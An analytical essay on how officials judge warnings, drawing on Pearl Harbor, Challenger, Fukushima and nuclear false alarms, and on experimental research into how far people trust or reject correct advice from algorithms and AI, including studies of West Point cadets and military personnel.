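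Rulings in 2026 have not settled the matter. According to Xinhua, the Osaka District Court again cleared the state on 2 September, reasoning that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, but ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs. On 16 October the Sendai High Court also ordered TEPCO to pay in another case, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). These awards don't show that the tsunami was foreseeable, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage whether or not it was negligent.

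The 2025 rulings don't show that TEPCO was right to wait, either. A criminal court rightly requires the accuser to prove guilt, and it is reasonable to want strong evidence before ruining four people financially, but an engineer needs much less evidence to decide to waterproof a room. The High Court seems to have recognised part of this difference. According to Greens Japan, it said that a nuclear operator has a social duty to use the latest knowledge to prevent accidents, and that the executives bore great social responsibility.

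### Judging a forecast without a precedent

A leader who doubts a spy can ask how the spy knows, who gains from the report and whether a second source confirms it. These questions help less with a forecast of a rare event. Nobody has seen the event, the forecasters may have had no chance to build a track record, and a second model may rest on the same few earthquakes or flights as the first. The leader has to judge the data and the assumptions, which usually takes expertise the leader lacks.

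A safety record can also seem more reassuring than it is. If every shuttle flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. None of those flights had taken place in freezing weather, so they were even weaker evidence that Challenger's final launch would be safe. Similarly, a wave that comes once in 500 years has a 92% chance of not occurring in a 40-year period.

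The managers' starting estimates made this worse. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Evidence 20 times as likely to appear before a disaster as before a safe flight would raise the engineers' estimate to about 1 in 6, but the managers' to only about 1 in 5,000. NASA had flown far too few flights to support the managers' figure.

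TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami also came close to the actual height partly by luck, since the earthquake it modelled was far smaller than the one that struck. Someone who rejected the forecast because of valid doubts about its details would still have missed the danger of flooding above 10 metres.

An algorithm's forecast of an unprecedented attack would raise the same difficulties. It would also be harder to question if nobody could explain how the system reached it, whereas Boisjoly could explain why cold rubber seals badly. Neither Challenger nor Fukushima is evidence of algorithm aversion, though, because the doubted warnings came from people. Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and TEPCO's doubted a panel of earthquake experts.

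Dalal and his co-authors thought the key question before the launch was what would count as proof that it was unsafe. Nobody on the call seems to have asked it. If Mulloy had said beforehand what probability of failure would make him wait, Boisjoly would have known what he had to show, and Mulloy could not have raised the standard after hearing Boisjoly's evidence.

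## How much the historical cases can prove

Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa, the Yom Kippur War, *Challenger* and Fukushima are famous because the danger was real. Historians write far less about warnings officials dismissed that came to nothing. So even a long list of disbelieved true warnings can't show by itself that people disbelieve warnings too often.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Suppose two leaders each dismissed many warnings of attack over a long career because they thought each warning had only a 2% chance of being true.

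| | Leader A | Leader B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings dismissed as 2% likely | 1,000 | 50 |
| Times the attack came | 20 | 20 |
| Times nothing happened | 980 | 30 |
| Share of dismissed warnings that were true | 2% | 40% |

Leader A is well calibrated, meaning that events A considers 2% likely happen 2% of the time. Leader B's estimates are far too low. But a historian who studied only the attacks would find 20 disbelieved true warnings in each career and could write much the same account of both. The historian could distinguish the leaders only by counting the harmless warnings, which leave few records. Leader A may not have made a mistake, since ignoring all 1,000 warnings was the right policy if acting was worthwhile only when an attack was more than, say, 5% likely.

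A true warning can also look false afterwards if a leader believes it and prepares, and the enemy then calls off the attack. This may have happened with Israel's alert in May 1973. When such warnings are counted as false, disbelief looks more common among true warnings than it was.

### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter raised a related problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which drew on the congressional hearings, memoirs and her own interviews. She called clues to a particular danger signals, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around them noise, and argued that the signals stand out only after people know which danger they pointed to. American codebreakers were reading many of Japan's secret messages, so officials had plenty of signals. But officials also had good reasons to expect an attack on the Philippines, and they had put forces on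 high alert several times in 1940 and 1941 when no attack followed.

Her argument fits the analysts in Washington better than it fits Kermit Tyler, who heard about the radar contact directly from the operator.

In a 1978 article, Betts went further and argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders interpret it to fit what they already believe. Reforms help only a little because each creates problems of its own, such as the extra false alarms from a more sensitive warning system. If Betts is right, even a country with the best possible intelligence service will sometimes suffer a surprise attack. But this doesn't show that existing services are close to the best possible.

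### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgment of how predictable it was. In his chapter *Hindsight bias*, he writes that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced this work. He read it as showing that hindsight led people to blame Admiral Kimmel for missing signals that noise had obscured.

An online essay, also called *Hindsight bias*, describes the best-known experimental design. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about. Four groups each read a different "actual" outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A fifth group read no outcome. All five then estimated the probability they would have given each outcome in advance. Each of the first four groups gave its own outcome a higher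 probability than the fifth group did. For example, the fifth group put a British victory at about 34%, compared with 57% in the group told that the British had won.

An outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore asked people in a second experiment to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and they still favoured the outcome they knew. Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and got the same result. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper. Many studies using other tasks have found hindsight bias, so the effect is probably real, but its size in this experiment is uncertain.

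Even a modest effect could change an inquiry's verdict. If a precaution was worth taking only if the probability of disaster was above 50%, an investigator whose estimate had risen from 34% to 57% would call a reasonable decision negligent. Every official inquiry into a disaster faces this risk, including those that judged Tyler and Zeira.

### Cases that survive the objection

Some decisions were wrong whether or not the danger was real, because somebody skipped a simple check. Tyler did not telephone Major Bergquist or, as Copple points out, try to contact the aircraft by radio. Zeira left his listening devices switched off, and the *Vincennes* crew did not recheck the altitude.

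The American missile-warning system shows that people can make such checks routinely, even if a sceptic is right that these checks look obvious only because we know what they would have revealed, and that officials skip thousands of similar ones without harm. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and sensor changes between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day.

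Other cases remain convincing because the evidence was strong at the time. Before Arnhem, decrypted orders and Dutch observers independently placed the same SS division near the town. In the last days before Barbarossa, German ships were leaving port half loaded and Berlin had presented no demands, but Stalin's earlier doubts, in March 1941, are much harder to condemn.

Dissenters who proved right are weaker evidence than they seem. In any given month, somebody in a large intelligence service probably expects war, and historians remember the person who expected it when it came. If a dissenter wrote down their reasons beforehand, those reasons are better evidence than the prediction.

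The surviving cases show that people sometimes reject true warnings for bad reasons, and in some detail how this happens. They can't show how often it happens or whether believing too readily is more common.

### Nuclear alarms that people rightly rejected

By contrast, no publicly known warning of nuclear attack has been true. In the same 18 months, American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to the routine ones. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level, a missile attack conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

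The first of the four alarms came on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes the call he received at four that morning as military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, but he did not. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained. No second radar confirmed the launch, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

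On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that analyses warning data, showed a mass Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this, reporting that software used to test the computers with a simulated attack had somehow fed the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the fault.

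Officers checked the display against the sensors that supplied its data. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, reported to President Jimmy Carter that the officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute (report forwarded to Brzezinski in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

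The alarm may have come within a minute of reaching Carter. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with reports of 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and its date is uncertain. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, while the researcher Pavel Podvig, on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), connects it with an alarm in June 1980 that began at about 2:25 in the morning.

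NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles, then 200 and later 2,020. Within about two minutes, the duty officer there had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

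According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had three reasons to reject the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Podvig finds no good reason for the delay and thinks the officers put their checklists ahead of the sensor data. Hart and Goldwater thought the duty officer had called the senior conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat.

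The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown promised Carter he would ensure that repeated false alarms did not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Strategic Air Command then changed its rule. Its duty officer had been required to alert the crews at any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to check NORAD's message against the sensors first. This made needless alerts less likely but would cause some delay in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have coped with a real attack that began while they were still tracing stray data. Nobody could answer that from the record. False reports continued after the repairs, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from the GAO, Congress's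 audit office.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), Forden, Podvig and Postol think that sunlight caused the Soviet alarm Petrov handled in September 1983. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, an American missile field in Montana and a Soviet satellite lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported five launches in succession.

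Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radars could not rule out an attack at first, because they could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, roughly half the warning time the satellites were meant to give. Petrov told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened.

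The alarm probably went no higher than the General Staff. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) notes that at least three layers of command stood above Petrov's post and argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on its territory. On this view, Petrov made a brave and correct decision but did not single-handedly prevent a war.

Petrov's main argument was a theory about how an enemy would attack, much like Stalin's belief that Hitler would present demands first. If the United States had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, historians might now cite his reasoning alongside Stalin's as an example of dismissing a true warning. Petrov had better grounds for doubt than Stalin, including that the sensor was new and unproven, but his argument is certainly better regarded because the alarm turned out to be false.

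In the Norwegian rocket alarm of January 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a real rocket. Norway had launched it for scientific research and had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The Russian military took any unidentified launch there seriously because American submarines sometimes patrolled the area, as the former missile officer Bruce Blair explained in PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the general on duty sent the alert to the highest level, perhaps because he feared that even a single missile could disable Russian electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Petrov, by contrast, had been reassured that his alarm showed only five missiles.

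The alert activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, so it came closer to a national leader than any of the other alarms. The Russians identified the rocket as harmless within minutes, apparently by tracking its path, but they have never officially released the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, some American experts have called the incident a near-catastrophe, but Podvig thinks they have seriously exaggerated the danger.

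### Two reference classes

Officers correctly rejected every one of these alarms, but someone who rejected all alarms without looking would have been right every time too. Because all the alarms were false, these cases can't show whether the same officers would have believed a true one. The evidence of their good judgment is what they did, above all comparing the displays with independent sensors.

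The conventional and nuclear cases therefore belong to different reference classes, the sets of comparable events used to estimate a base rate. Most of the conventional warnings were strategic and built up over weeks, often from human sources, while an enemy was visibly preparing. The nuclear alarms were tactical, came from machines and left only minutes to judge them. A leader who learned only from 1941 and 1973 would be too ready to believe a missile alarm, while one who learned only from 1979 to 1995 might reject every alarm.

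Neither class gives a reliable base rate. Historians have left most of the false warnings out of the conventional cases, and the nuclear record is too short to rule out even a fairly high rate of true alarms. If each of the 147 possible threats had carried a 2% chance of being a real attack, the chance that all of them were harmless would have been about 5%. The real chance of an attack was surely much lower than 2%, but that judgment rests on what people know about the superpowers' intentions rather than on the count.

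An alarm during a war between nuclear powers would fit neither class well. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes officers' scepticism in 1979 to low tension, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that they might have reacted more dangerously in a crisis. Petrov's alarm is the main counterexample, since he doubted it at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack.

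## Why people reject correct advice from algorithms

The best evidence on whether people reject correct advice because it came from a machine is from laboratory experiments in which researchers give two groups the same advice and tell only one group that it came from a computer. Pearl Harbor can't settle the question, because we can't know whether Kermit Tyler would have believed a human lookout in place of the radar.

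### What a study has to compare

Someone who rejects correct advice from an algorithm might have rejected the same advice from a colleague. Testing each possible explanation for the rejection requires a separate comparison.

| Explanation | What a study must compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion | The same advice with a human and an algorithmic label, when people know that the algorithm is more accurate | People follow the algorithm less |
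| Advice discounting | A person's first judgment, the advice and the final judgment | People move too little towards good advice, whoever gave it |
| Reasonable doubt about an untested system | The same system with and without evidence of its accuracy | People follow it more once they have seen a good record |
| Selective adherence | Equally reliable advice for and against what a person believes | People give welcome advice more weight than unwelcome advice |

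Researchers measure discounting with a figure called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move 30 to 35% of the way from their own estimate towards another person's advice. For someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds and hears an estimate of 160, moving 30% of the way means settling on 146. People would generally be more accurate if they moved halfway. So a study that only lets people choose between their own judgment and an algorithm's can't distinguish distrust of algorithms from too much trust in themselves.

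### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people predicted how well business-school students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. On average, the model would have earned them $1.78 and their own predictions $1.38.

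Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

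Seeing the model's results made people less likely to bet on it, but many still did. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Some loss of confidence in the model was also justified. People in that study who had seen no results expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Those who saw its errors learned that it was less accurate than people expected, but they mistakenly preferred a human forecaster, who on average placed only about 2 exactly right.

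Overconfidence could explain part of this, because most of the studies had participants choose between the model and their own judgment. In the last study, 354 people instead chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, which is better evidence of algorithm aversion. But they were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than earlier participants had been to choose it over themselves.

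*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether people would use a model more if they could adjust its predictions. In one study, 288 people predicted pupils' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points. In a later online study, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, 68% chose one they could adjust by just 2 points, and 71% chose one they could adjust by 10. People who could make adjustments also made more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model. This remedy suits numerical forecasts, but a yes-or-no alarm can't be adjusted by a small amount.

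### People who preferred the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar when people forecast the popularity of songs (37% and 21%) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). The team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected participants to give less weight to the algorithm's advice than to other people's.

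People can trust an algorithm more than a human adviser and still reject most of its advice. In one experiment, participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people and the human advice came from one person. By the researchers' benchmark, they should have moved all the way to the algorithm's estimate and halfway to the person's. They moved 34% of the way to the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way to the person's.

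### Why the results differ

Logg's and Dietvorst's findings differ largely because of whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg's participants had never seen one. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen a mistake either preferred the model or were about evenly divided, so the two teams largely agree about how people treat an algorithm they have not yet seen fail.

People are also less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgment than over someone else's. When Logg's team reused the airline task without showing any results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

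Logg's team found that expertise reduced the use of advice from both people and algorithms. They gave four estimation and forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who heavily discounted both kinds of advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the general public's. A general tendency to discount advice explains their behaviour at least as well as algorithm aversion does, although *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this research for the claim that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts.

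The type of task also matters, though researchers disagree about how. A 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, as summarised in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), found more aversion to algorithms on subjective tasks. But Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even on romantic attraction, which is highly subjective.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that earlier research found people more cautious about algorithms when more depends on the decision. Dietvorst's participants could win at most $10 and Logg's mostly entered raffles, so these experiments may understate how much people would distrust algorithms in a grave decision.

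### Where the evidence stands in 2026

The review *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were on average slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people dealing with a human respond more favourably than the average person dealing with AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The review concludes that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

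*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not require attention to an individual's circumstances, as in forecasting a product's sales. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people preferred a human if either condition was not met. A warning of attack does not require attention to an individual's circumstances, so on this account a leader's attitude would depend mainly on how capable the system seemed.

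Both reviews mostly concern whether people like or prefer AI. Someone who prefers a human doctor may still follow a computer's correct diagnosis, so neither average shows how often people reject correct advice.

Experiments with current language models find little initial aversion to their advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 difficult questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, models that had consistently given good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for models that had given bad advice. Without that feedback, consistently wrong models persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for consistently helpful ones. In the last of four experiments, participants trusted language models 83%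 of the time and human advisers 65%. A good record also helped the models more than it helped the humans.

Trust in these models started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. That resembles Dietvorst's result, but here trusting the models less was often good judgment, since some of them were always wrong.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI tool's errors affect what people will pay to use it. The researchers showed 577 American adults a tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the same success rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by less than the tool's value did, so people undervalued it most when it was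 most reliable. They may have bid low partly because they had to write the instructions themselves. Errors on simple diagrams did not discourage people significantly more than errors on complex ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

Other work finds that people trust AI advice far too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though the advice was usually wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI. Paying them for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, because most of the advice was wrong, people had few chances to reject correct advice, so the experiments can't show whether that error is more common than accepting wrong advice.

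### Rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice

The broadest comparison, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

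In 100 typical cases, the AI would correctly contradict the person in about 21, and the person would keep their wrong answer in 14 of those. It would wrongly contradict them in about 13, and they would give up a right answer in about 3 of those. People would therefore reject correct advice nearly five times as often as they would give up a right answer because of wrong advice.

The participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad. If following correct advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, these averages give a *d′* of only about 0.4.

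People seem to reject correct advice largely because they are attached to their first answer. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice the rate at which the first person switched. The second person was worse at rejecting wrong advice, rejecting only 47% of it, but the procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. These results do not show algorithm aversion, because the analysis did not compare AI advice with the same advice from a human.

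Whether people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice can depend on how researchers count. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to estimate used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they followed wrong advice in the remaining 15.3%. By this count, rejecting correct advice was again more common. But the AI gave correct advice three times as often as wrong advice, and participants rejected only about 28% of the correct advice while following about 61% of the wrong advice, though some of them might have made the same mistakes on their own.

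The 28% figure is more useful for judging how people would treat a true warning, because it depends less on how often the system is wrong. But it comes from people pricing cars, who had no strong reason to hope the AI was mistaken.

Mishra and colleagues also found that people followed the AI's advice more when they could see that its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. This happened even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right.

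### Accepting the advice that fits

A person's average trust in a source can hide large differences in how much they trust each message. In 1944, Allied staffs discounted reports from Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted German messages, before Arnhem, but took its lack of warnings before the Ardennes offensive as a sign that no attack was coming. Similarly, an official who expects peace might disbelieve a system's correct warning of an attack but believe the same system when it wrongly reports that there is no threat.

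That pattern is not always a bias. Suppose the official puts the chance of an attack at 5%, and the system gives the right message 80% of the time whether or not an attack is coming. By Bayes' rule, an alarm should raise the estimate to about 17%, and an all-clear should lower it to about 1%. The official can reasonably think an attack is unlikely after either message. But an official who lowers the estimate to 1% after an all-clear and leaves it at 5% after an alarm is showing selective adherence.

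Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing a belief that should have no bearing on the decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this with ethnic stereotypes in the Netherlands, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). In a study of 904 people, participants read a prediction of teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, then made decisions about the teachers' contracts. They were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype, to a similar degree whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

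A repeat of the experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no selective adherence. Shortly before the repeat, a scandal had broken over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities used for childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to bias. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The first result may also have been less robust than it seemed.

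Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *'Just like I thought'* (2023) that Dutch police officers were more likely to trust and follow AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and that adding explanations did not increase their trust. This is weaker evidence of bias than the experiment with stereotypes, because an experienced officer can have good reason to doubt advice that contradicts their professional judgment.

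## Experiments with soldiers and simulated nuclear crises

Most participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion were civilians who guessed weights, prices or passenger numbers and lost little by ignoring good advice. A few studies come closer to a military warning because they use a military task or recruit soldiers. None has yet tested whether officers would believe a correct AI warning of nuclear attack.

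### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

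Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. After receiving advice, they changed their answer 23% of the time. Advice that is randomly right or wrong contradicts about half of all first answers, so if participants switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements. That is a fairly low rate for people who were nearly guessing and often had a supposedly well-tested adviser.

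Participants switched their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Those with perfect practice scores switched about 24% of the time for a well-tested human, 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for a poorly tested AI, so they may have been slightly averse to the AI.

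Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI. They estimated that people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion among the least informed, overtrust in the middle and good calibration among the most informed. But the group they call well calibrated switched less than the group they call averse, and a switching rate alone can't show who was right to switch.

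The paper's appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge helped them tell good advice from bad. But this share leaves out the answers they didn't change, so it doesn't count any of the correct advice they rejected.

### The West Point cadets

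In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more likely to follow correct advice. If so, officers' training might make a country less likely to act on false warnings without making it more likely to believe true ones.

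But the 44% figure is probably much too high. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials doesn't fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice. Only about half of those, or 260, should have involved a contradiction, but the published count is 516.

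| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice, estimated from the design | 519 | 1,580 |
| Trials in the published count | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Rough estimate without people who already agreed | 30 | 300 |

The count of people who rejected correct advice therefore seems to include people who did not switch because the AI agreed with their correct first answer. The appendix gives the survey questions and a second regression, but does not report how many first answers already agreed with the AI.

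The last row of the table shows what the numbers might look like without these people. Suppose the AI was right in exactly half of the trials, which is 258 for the cadets. If 229 of those ended without a switch, cadets switched to the right answer in the other 29. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258. They would then have rejected correct advice in about 30 of those 59 trials, or about half. The same calculation for civilians gives about 80%.

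These estimates are sensitive to assumptions, especially for the cadets. If the AI was right in 53% of trials, the cadets' estimate falls to about 30%. If the time limit cut the accuracy of their first answers to 65%, their estimate rises to about 68%. But cadets rejected correct advice less often than civilians did, unless time pressure eliminated most of their lead in first-answer accuracy. The published figures don't show this difference because more of the cadets' first answers were already correct.

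The correction also shrinks the gap between the two kinds of error. In the published figures, cadets rejected correct advice eleven times as often as they followed wrong advice. In the rough estimate, they rejected correct advice in 30 cases and followed wrong advice in 20, although they had far more chances to follow wrong advice because most of their first answers were right.

The result for wrong advice is better supported. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These rates are about twice the headline figures, as expected if half of the trials in the headline count had correct advice. Dividing 20 by 258 and 143 by 796 gives almost the same percentages. The regression also adjusted for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

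West Point's training might explain the difference, but the comparison can't show that. The cadets were volunteers, 72% of them were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and they took the test three years after the civilians did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also warier of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is on balance more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly tended to agree.

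### The same advice from a human

The cadets switched their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% of trials with the same advice from a human. The civilians switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These rates are about half the overall switching rates in the same paper, so they must measure something narrower, but they still show no sign that either group distrusted algorithms as such. Kahn and colleagues note that a person who keeps a first answer may simply be confident in it.

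The cadets responded more to how well the researchers said the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. This was sensible given what they knew, although the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system that recommends targets for military strikes. All 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and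 it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

This is the best evidence so far that soldiers sometimes discount an AI because it is an AI. A fixed difference in trust would produce the same pattern as distrust that grows with the stakes. Suppose an officer thinks human intelligence is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. If a strike would harm few civilians and he needs to be 70% sure, he approves it whichever source recommends it. If it would kill many and he needs to be 85% sure, he approves it only if human intelligence recommends it, even though his trust in the AI hasn't changed.

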